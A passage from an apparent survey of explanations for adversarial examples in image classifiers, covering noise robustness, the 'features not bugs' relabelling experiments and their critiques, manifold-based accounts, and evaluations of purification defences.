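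Ford and colleagues also proved a result that does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The five networks they tested came close to this limit. But the theorem is about the noisy copies, and the original photograph is not typical of them, so a classifier could fail on many noisy copies and still be correct everywhere near the original.

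The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small perturbations, but it is no better than an ordinary network on noisy digits. Ford and colleagues attributed this lack of improvement to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour, which is consistent with the pixel thresholds that such networks learn.

If errors in noise and adversarial errors are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 greatly improved accuracy in noise, and training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness. Several earlier defences that relied on masked gradients did not improve accuracy in noise, so measuring it is an easy way to check for masking.

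The formula can also explain why training on noise barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues, whose noise and attack both changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.25. A network with 1% error under noise with standard deviation 0.25 would have errors at an L2 distance of about 0.58. An attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image an L2 distance of 7, about 12 times as far. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 against much smaller attacks.

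Removing errors on noisy images is itself difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap for adversarial training.

### The size of a network's class regions

A newer geometric account concerns the regions that networks assign to each class rather than the distribution of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions they vary in. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary in about 10.

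If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every image is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model with randomly placed ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from very low to 3,072. The account predicts that networks with lower-dimensional class regions will be more robust, and Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 networks. The account does not imply that vulnerability is unavoidable, since a different network could have smaller regions.

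The correlation is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because the measurement method partly produces it. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random pixels, which vary in all 3,072 dimensions, and adjusting them until the network classified them with high confidence. A fragile network needs only tiny adjustments, so the samples stay close to the random starting points and appear to fill nearly every dimension. A robust network needs larger adjustments, which can reduce the measured dimension. A better test would change the dimension of the class regions directly, without adversarial training, and check whether robustness rises.

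## The view that perturbations carry useful features of the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that people can't see but that help a network classify new images correctly. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" just as well. If a small change can reverse the texture, an attacker can exploit it. On the geometric view, by contrast, a perturbation moves an image to the nearest error and doesn't need to carry any meaning.

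### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in this account, is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

A useful feature is robust if some of this correlation survives the worst change δ in the allowed set S:

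E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful on natural data, but the worst perturbations make its correlation with the label negative.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrated this with two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ. Unlike the clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, these can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. It relies heavily on any direction in which the clouds are narrow compared with the gap between them, even if the gap is tiny. The attacker's perturbation is limited by its ordinary L2 length, which does not depend on the clouds' shape, so crossing a tiny gap takes only a small perturbation.

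Suppose each input has two coordinates. In class +1, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.02. Class −1 has the opposite means. The best weights are 4 and 250, and the resulting classifier makes about four errors in 100 million. But an attacker can change its output on a typical input with a perturbation of length 0.12, almost all of it in the second coordinate. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would be wrong 2.3% of the time, and the attacker would need a perturbation of length 1.

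In this model, robust training finds the correct centres but treats the clouds as wider than they are in every direction. Adding 0.1 to both variances in the example changes the weights to about 2.9 and 1.0. The attacker then needs a perturbation of about 0.98, but the error rate on unperturbed inputs rises to about 2%. The account predicts this kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness.

### The relabelling experiment

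If perturbations contain useful features, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and use PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to perturb the image until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
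4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Under random relabelling, each picture's target class is chosen at random, so its visible content is almost unrelated to its label. Fixed relabelling shifts every class to the next one, so all the dogs are labelled "frog", and a network that learned from the visible content would classify ordinary dogs as frogs.

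The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly after random relabelling and 43.7% after fixed relabelling. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine broad groups, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. A perturbation of length 0.2 moves the second coordinate of a typical input from 0.1 to −0.1, the mean for the other class, and barely changes the first. After fixed relabelling, the inputs labelled −1 have coordinate means of about 1 and −0.1. The best classifier for this dataset has weights of about −4 and 250. The first weight has the wrong sign for ordinary inputs, but the second coordinate is so much more reliable that the classifier is wrong on only about one ordinary input in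 20,000.

The view that perturbations are meaningless glitches makes a different prediction. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) imagined a classifier that gives a large weight to a property unrelated to the classes of natural images. An attacker would exploit that property, and a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn to rely on it. The property would be useless on ordinary images, so accuracy on them should be about 10% if the training images were relabelled at random. If every image in a class were given the same wrong label, accuracy should be close to zero, because the only other thing the network could learn is to match each class's visible content to that wrong label.

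A control experiment supports this reasoning. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations for fixed relabelling, the new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of ordinary test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. A new network trained with perturbations from an ordinary network gave the correct label for 43.7% and the shifted label for 16.2%, which shows that it had learned more from the invisible changes than from the visible content.

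Gradient masking can't explain these results, because the experiment measures accuracy on unperturbed images and doesn't depend on any attack failing.

The account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used this to make a new prediction, that network designs which learn more from a ResNet-50's relabelled adversarial examples should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for that ResNet-50. The pattern held across the five designs they tested.

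### The robustified dataset

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove these features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to construct new training images. For each training image x, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. In the resulting dataset, only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label.

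As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way but with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Unperturbed images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
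| Standard, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images produced some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did. The robustness held up when Ilyas and colleagues attacked with 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss.

L-infinity attacks leave less of this robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 14.35% robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack. In a different set-up, AutoAttack left only 3.52%. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on their own robustified dataset. It kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, where their adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

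Crawford and colleagues also investigated why so much robustness is lost. They used the network trained on robustified images to filter images again, and the results looked like those from an ordinary network. The network was apparently using non-robust features again. Their explanation is that a robust pattern, such as the shape of a dog, contains many smaller patterns that are useful but fragile, and standard training can learn those instead.

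Engstrom and colleagues concluded from the robustified dataset that adversarial examples are not due entirely to the training procedure, because the same procedure produces a more robust network when the data change. This is right for small perturbation budgets, but at 8/255 the network has almost no robustness to explain. Making the dataset also required an adversarially trained network.

### The *Distill* exchange

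*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper in August 2019, together with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the exchange. Two commentators who had doubted the result of the relabelling experiment repeated it with their own code and obtained the same result. No attempt at replication failed. Three of the comments were about the nature of non-robust features. One described simple linear examples, one treated the features as a special case of the superficial correlations that networks often rely on, and one found that robust networks are better at transferring the style of one picture to another. The other three comments tested the interpretation of the relabelling experiment.

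In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) questioned this view and looked for perturbations that contain no useful features. The attack uses the target network and ten others of the same design, trained from different random starts. Each step pushes the target network's prediction towards the target class and the other ten networks' predictions towards the correct class. Features that all the networks share don't help this attack, so it has to find weaknesses specific to the target network.

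The attack almost always succeeded, and the resulting images almost never fooled a freshly trained network. Nakkiran then used them for fixed relabelling.

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Correct labels after training on them | Shifted labels after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
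| Ordinary PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on images from the new attack labeled ordinary test images correctly less than 3% of the time. It had learned only the visible content, as the glitch account predicts. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features, and an attacker can find them near almost any image.

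The rows for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. In the L-infinity version, the new network followed the visible content more often than the invisible changes, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found, so networks evidently don't prefer non-robust features in every setting. The network's 23.7% accuracy is still far above what we would expect if the perturbations were only glitches.

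Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features to learn. Every image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from pixel noise of up to 0.1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed the network's prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility in this case came from fitting the wrong labels.

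Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. Any robust feature can be made non-robust without changing its values on natural data, by redefining it at unnatural inputs that a small perturbation can reach. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose. It also covers features made by adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one. They point out that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-relabelling result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

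Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images have not been perturbed. A ResNet-18 trained briefly on CIFAR-10 reached 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace had it label the training images, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and trained a new network on those images with their wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained to read MNIST digits labelled photographs of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those photographs and labels reached 91.04% on real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, which is a form of distillation, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

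Engstrom and colleagues replied that distilling features is what their hypothesis describes. A network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog teaches its copy to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is useful on average. If the original network had relied on meaningless quirks, the copy would generalise badly. They also pointed out that agreement with a trained network is not enough, because the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images agree with the attacked network, yet the images teach a new network almost nothing about the correct classes.

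The reply answers the claim that distillation makes useful features unnecessary. But Wallace's results show that successful learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of non-robust features, since a green background is a fairly robust feature. The case for non-robust features depends on the small perturbation budget and, above all, on fixed relabelling, where a model that relied on robust features would predict the wrong class.

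Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether random relabelling removes robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are at first uncorrelated with this feature, but every perturbation shifts it towards the assigned label. A network could learn this weak correlation and apply it to ordinary images, where the feature is at full strength.

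Goh measured the leakage using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained only on these features of the randomly relabelled images reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The true leakage could be greater, because a deep robust network has better features than a linear one. With fixed relabelling, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh therefore found no leakage in that case and considered it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the 43.7% accuracy from fixed relabelling. This makes the 43.7% better evidence that perturbations carry useful features than the 63.3% from random relabelling.

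### From all adversarial examples to some

The paper's title and abstract suggest that adversarial examples in general come from useful features, and many readers understood the paper that way. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. They accepted that the dataset is not the only cause, and that overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples. But they maintained that fixing such bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as networks learn useful but fragile features. They now cite Nakkiran's construction in a footnote to the paper and say there that other causes are possible.

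The broad claim failed, whether or not anyone intended it. The narrower claim is harder to test, because it allows both kinds of adversarial example in any proportion. But it implies that the two findings are linked, so that perturbations should fool other networks if a new network can learn something from them, and not otherwise. Nakkiran's results fit this prediction, and Engstrom and colleagues report that those results lie close to the trend line for the five network designs.

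Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is by measuring how much each adversarial example changed the output of four other networks of the same design. They scaled the result so that 1 means as large a change as swapping the picture for one from the target class, and they treated examples with scores near 0 as bugs. With a cut-off of 0.1, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

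These figures don't independently confirm the theory, because the measure rests on the assumption that whatever several networks share must come from the data, and networks of the same design might share weaknesses for other reasons. But the two kinds behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, the attacked network still gave the attacker's label for 95.1% of them. The same changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of the bugs.

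Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change a little, also affects the two kinds differently. At 3/255 it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average perturbation needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at 0.013 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

### Replications on other images

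Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) did the same in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied random relabelling to five sets of small medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and tissue slides. New networks trained on the relabelled images did well above chance on all five. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over the classes for the medical sets.

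| Source | Images | Random relabelling | Fixed relabelling | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 10% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | CIFAR-10 | – | 33.2% | 10% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | – | 23.7% | 10% |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10% |
| Springer and colleagues | ImageNet, nine groups | 49.2% | 38.3% | 11% |
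| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% | 10% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Tissue slides | 59.2% | – | 11% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 81.6% | – | 50% |

The size of the effect varies considerably with the attack and the training settings, but every figure is above chance. Crawford and colleagues also confirmed Nakkiran's result. Networks trained on perturbations designed not to transfer reached only 11.3% accuracy after random relabelling and 7.8% after fixed relabelling.

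Mouton and colleagues found that the non-robust features in medical images are also fragile to changes that aren't adversarial. When they blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, networks trained only on these features did little better than chance on most of the datasets. This fits the idea that the features are useful but brittle, though the definition of a non-robust feature requires only that an adversarial perturbation can reverse it.

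### What the features are

A non-robust feature might be an artifact of data collection, such as a trace left by a camera, or a small part of something people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues tested the second possibility by training networks on relabelled images and evaluating them on robustified ones. If non-robust features were unrelated to the visible patterns, networks trained after random relabelling should have done no better than chance, and those trained after fixed relabelling worse.

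On robustified CIFAR-10 images, made with robust networks of various strengths, networks reached 21% to 23% accuracy when trained after random relabelling and 11% to 14% when trained after fixed relabelling. The ImageNet results were clearer, with accuracy of 22% to 24% after fixed relabelling, about twice chance. Springer and colleagues concluded that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. This would explain why Crawford and colleagues saw non-robust features return after training on robustified images.

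In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered photographs that networks misclassify because of non-robust features. Of 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 2,140 wrong that an adversarially trained one got right, and the reverse was true of 5,002. When they removed fine detail from the 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They concluded that the fine detail had misled it.

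Some of that recovery is a selection effect. The ordinary network originally misclassified all 2,140 photographs, so changing them could only raise its score. Trimming a 2% border removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but about as many others took their place. In any case, the theory allows for such photographs, because a feature counts as useful if it predicts the label on average.

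In a further test, Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto another photograph. The second photograph got the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the features in the fine detail seem to work only in combination with the rest of the picture.

### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels, using three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond alike to two altered copies of a picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. They applied each method to images filtered by an ordinary classifier, then trained a linear classifier on the features the network had learned.

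Li and colleagues scored each method relative to its own accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones, and the lowest score for non-robust features with any method was 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, diffusion training scored 0.86 with robust features and 0.14 with non-robust ones, while ordinary training with labels scored 0.88 and 0.65. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and "not real features".

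That conclusion goes too far. The filtered images appear to show things unrelated to their labels, and a method that never sees the labels will mostly learn what is visible. Such a method would probably do badly even if the faint patterns were real properties of each class. Also, under the 2019 definition, a feature is useful only in relation to a label.

Their findings on transfer are harder to explain away. Adversarial examples transferred easily between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Ilyas and colleagues had expected any two networks trained on similar data to learn similar non-robust features. That held for networks trained with labels but not across training methods, so the features depend on how a network is trained as well as on the data.

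### Why networks learn them

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a feature to CIFAR-10 by giving every image a simple, faint pattern of light and dark areas that marked its class. The pattern changed each pixel value by 8/255. A network with standard training used only the pattern. It classified images with the correct pattern almost perfectly, did no better than chance on the original images, and got nearly everything wrong when the images carried another class's pattern. A network adversarially trained with PGD at 6/255 used both the pattern and the original content.

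They also trained networks against one-step FGSM attacks. At first such a network used both the designed pattern and the original content, but after about eight passes through the data it stopped using the content and its robust accuracy fell to zero. This collapse does not occur on unmodified CIFAR-10 at that budget. The experiment confirms that networks under standard training will rely on an easy, predictive pattern over more robust content, even when the content alone would be enough for high accuracy. But the researchers designed the pattern to be easy to learn, so the result doesn't show that networks rely on natural non-robust features for the same reason.

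*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that similar behaviour occurs in simplified data. When the data contain a robust and a non-robust feature, standard training mainly learns the non-robust one, and adversarial training strengthens the robust one. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns against relying too heavily on such models. It proves that, for two Gaussian classes, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy after training on data perturbed so strongly that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled, but this does not hold for CIFAR-10.

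### How much the relabelling result counts for the account

The relabelling result was a risky prediction. If perturbations were meaningless, fixed relabelling should have produced accuracy near zero, and the two researchers who first repeated the experiment had expected it to fail. Ilyas and colleagues published the prediction and the result together, so we have only their word that the prediction came first. The later tests were done after the prediction was published, with those on medical images coming seven years later. The claim that standard attacks alter useful features is therefore confirmed for networks trained with labels. The prediction about robustified data is confirmed only for small budgets.

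Some rival accounts can absorb the result. In a linear classifier with weights w, the best L2 perturbation towards class t (+1 or −1) is ε t w / ‖w‖. Under random relabelling, t has nothing to do with the original image x, so over many images

average of t × (x + ε t w / ‖w‖) ≈ ε w / ‖w‖

A learner that averages its examples in this way recovers the original weights, apart from their scale, and so matches the original accuracy. The linear view therefore implies that random relabelling should work, at least for classifiers that are close to linear. Nobody seems to have pointed this out before 2019, so the result counts only as accommodation. The linear view also supports Wallace's reading, because it implies that the perturbations pass on whatever the first classifier learned. But if that classifier is accurate, what it learned includes useful features, so the linear view and the features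 account are compatible here.

The result also fits the data account. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training has to ignore non-robust features, which leaves less information in each image, so training needs more images. In another reading, based on superposition, adversarial training reduces the overlap between features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that this happens because a network that drops its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

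The pocket and geometric accounts fit this result less well, because neither explains why the direction from a photograph of a dog to the nearest "frog" error should help a new network recognise real frogs. The concentration theorems don't rule the result out, since they concern only how close the errors are. But anyone who relied on geometry alone would have expected the new networks to do no better than chance.

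## The view that adversarial examples lie away from natural data

The relabelling experiment suggests that perturbations contain patterns found in natural images. Other explanations start from the opposite idea, that a perturbation moves an image off the data manifold, where natural images are assumed to lie. Standard training checks a network's answers only on this manifold.

In the simplest version of this view, networks guess badly in low-density regions that training never covered. It predicts that moving an altered image back onto the manifold of natural images will restore the correct answer. Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries that tilt towards the data, and expected stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) to weaken the effect. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine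 Learning*, proposed that the boundary stays close to the manifold and dips around the training images, so that adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues argued in 2026 that the regions networks assign to each class have far too many dimensions, and predicted that these regions would have fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

### Tilted boundaries

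A classifier's accuracy depends only on how its boundary divides the data, so the boundary can tilt with little effect on accuracy along almost any direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of such a tilt for inputs with two coordinates. The first separates the classes and has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Turning the classifier's weights from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first coordinate changes the predicted label of 0.2% of inputs, but an input that started 0.99 from the boundary ends up 0.16 from it.

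They measured tilt as the angle between a linear classifier's weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. In one test, they replaced 5% of their half-noise images, on which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples, with random pixels. An SVM that could tolerate some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees, while one that had to fit every image tilted by 87 degrees, and faint, noise-like perturbations then changed its answers. On handwritten 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularisation, and the most tilted classifiers had overfitted the training digits. These results confirm the prediction for linear classifiers.

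Tanay and Griffin also suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from overfitting. The evidence is mostly against this. The extra training images that Carmon and colleagues used should have reduced overfitting, but they did not make a network robust under standard training. Perturbations can also teach a new network to classify test images, which they could not do if the boundary had tilted only to fit accidents of the training set. Overfitting can cause fragility, as Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels showed, but it does not seem to be the usual cause.

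Tilting can also happen without overfitting. In the two-coordinate example for the features account, the most accurate classifier has weights of 4 and 250, which puts it about 83 degrees from the line between the class averages. It tilts because the narrow coordinate is useful. Tanay and Griffin allowed for this kind of adversarial example, which comes with a gain in accuracy, but they didn't think it was the main kind in deep networks.

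Later results have supported their proposed remedy more than their diagnosis. They found that regularisation worked only when it applied directly to pixel values. When they scaled up the rare directions of variation in a set of digits and trained an SVM on the result, it had a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it. The later penalties on curvature and local non-linearity measure how a network responds to changes in the input pixels, and they made deep networks more robust. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes the tilt. This would explain why adversarial examples for robust networks lie closer to the manifold, but that observation prompted the conjecture, so explaining it counts only as accommodation.

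### The dimpled manifold

In the dimpled manifold model, natural images lie on a manifold, which can be pictured as a flat sheet in a room with images of cats and dogs scattered across it. The network's decision boundary is a second, flexible sheet. Early in training it moves until it nearly coincides with the first, and then it bends slightly below the cats and above the dogs. An attacker can therefore move a cat a tiny distance down, through the shallow dimple, into a vast region that the network labels "dog" although nothing there looks like one. The dimples can be shallow because the network has steep gradients perpendicular to the first sheet.

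Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in two and three dimensions and watched the decision boundary first move close to the data, then form shallow dents around individual points. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training began, so this is weak evidence that the boundary started far from the data and moved towards it.

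One study tested whether adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold of natural images. It estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it. It then divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means that the perturbation points mostly away from natural images. The study also compared attacks confined to the manifold with unrestricted ones.

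| Images | Dimensions of image and manifold | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for an attack | Length of attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 and 16 | 7.00 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 and 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 and 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.50 | 5.70 |

The perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is nearly every direction, because the manifold has so few dimensions. Shamir and colleagues note that perturbations show a preference for leaving the manifold only if their ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold movement is higher than that of random vectors. By that standard, the prediction succeeded narrowly on CIFAR-10 and failed on MNIST and ImageNet, where perturbations followed the manifold more than random vectors do. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear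 classifier can classify it.

The last column adds little. A network is often nearly linear near an image. When it is, confining an attack to the manifold lengthens it by about the ratio in the previous column, because the attack can use only the part of the gradient along the manifold. The measured figures are close to that ratio, and would be much the same for a network whose gradients had no special relation to the manifold.

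The estimate of the manifold is also crude. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 7.88, about 26 times the length of a typical perturbation. An autoencoder discards fine detail first, so a faint texture that distinguishes cats from dogs would count as off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues equate off-manifold directions with non-robust features and call the two accounts complementary.

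They also proposed an explanation for the relabelling experiment. An attack on a cat moves it down through the boundary, and the new network has to learn to label the lowered cat a "dog". If the new network's dimples are shallower than the length of the perturbation, its boundary ends up between the lowered cat and the original, so it classifies the original correctly. The argument works, but they supported it with a diagram rather than a test of dimple depth, and it came two years after the result. They did not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

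### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, so leaving it cannot be the whole explanation. Gilmer and colleagues found some on their concentric spheres. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, then looked for on-manifold examples in more realistic images. They generated letters from A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so they knew exactly which images were on the manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they used generative models to approximate the manifold.

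Ordinary PGD attacks moved the letters off the manifold almost at a right angle, and the nearest point on the manifold to an altered letter was nearly always the original. As with the dimpled manifold, geometry alone would produce this result. The search for the nearest point varied only about six quantities, which set the letter's position and shape, while the image has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would have less than 1% of its squared length in those six directions.

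Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples by changing the quantities that generate an image instead of its pixels. This showed that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, although they were harder to find. A person could describe the changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the network had adversarial training. They reached the same conclusion on faces when they measured the average size of the perturbation. This second measure matters because attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 might have succeeded too often to show any benefit from more data.

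This result favours the manifold view over the idea that standard training only needs more examples, because extra natural images give a network no information about regions where natural images never occur. The manifold view also fits the later failure of standard training on much larger datasets. However, the features account also predicts this failure, since a fragile pattern that helps with 250 images still helps with 40,000.

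### Purification

Purification defences test the low-density version directly. They pass each input through a generative model that should return it to the manifold, and then classify the result.

PixelDefend uses a model that estimates how probable an image is, and searches within the perturbation budget for a more probable one. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, and considered it impractical to compute gradients through the whole process. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend normally but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

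Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that its image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own digits, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence searches for the closest digit imperfectly and often changes these examples, so the researchers' best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

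DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds PGD more effective than AutoAttack against such defences. Estimates then fell to about 46%, including 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024), which computes the full gradient and averages it over many random runs of the purifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance, and accuracy drops to 16.8%.

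| Defence and images | Original figure | Under stronger attacks | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | – |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | – | 55% | 0% for a perfect version |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | About 46% | 16.8% with known random numbers |

A real attacker would not usually know the random numbers, so 46% is the fairer figure for security. But 16.8% is more useful for testing the theory, because randomness can hide adversarial examples without removing them.

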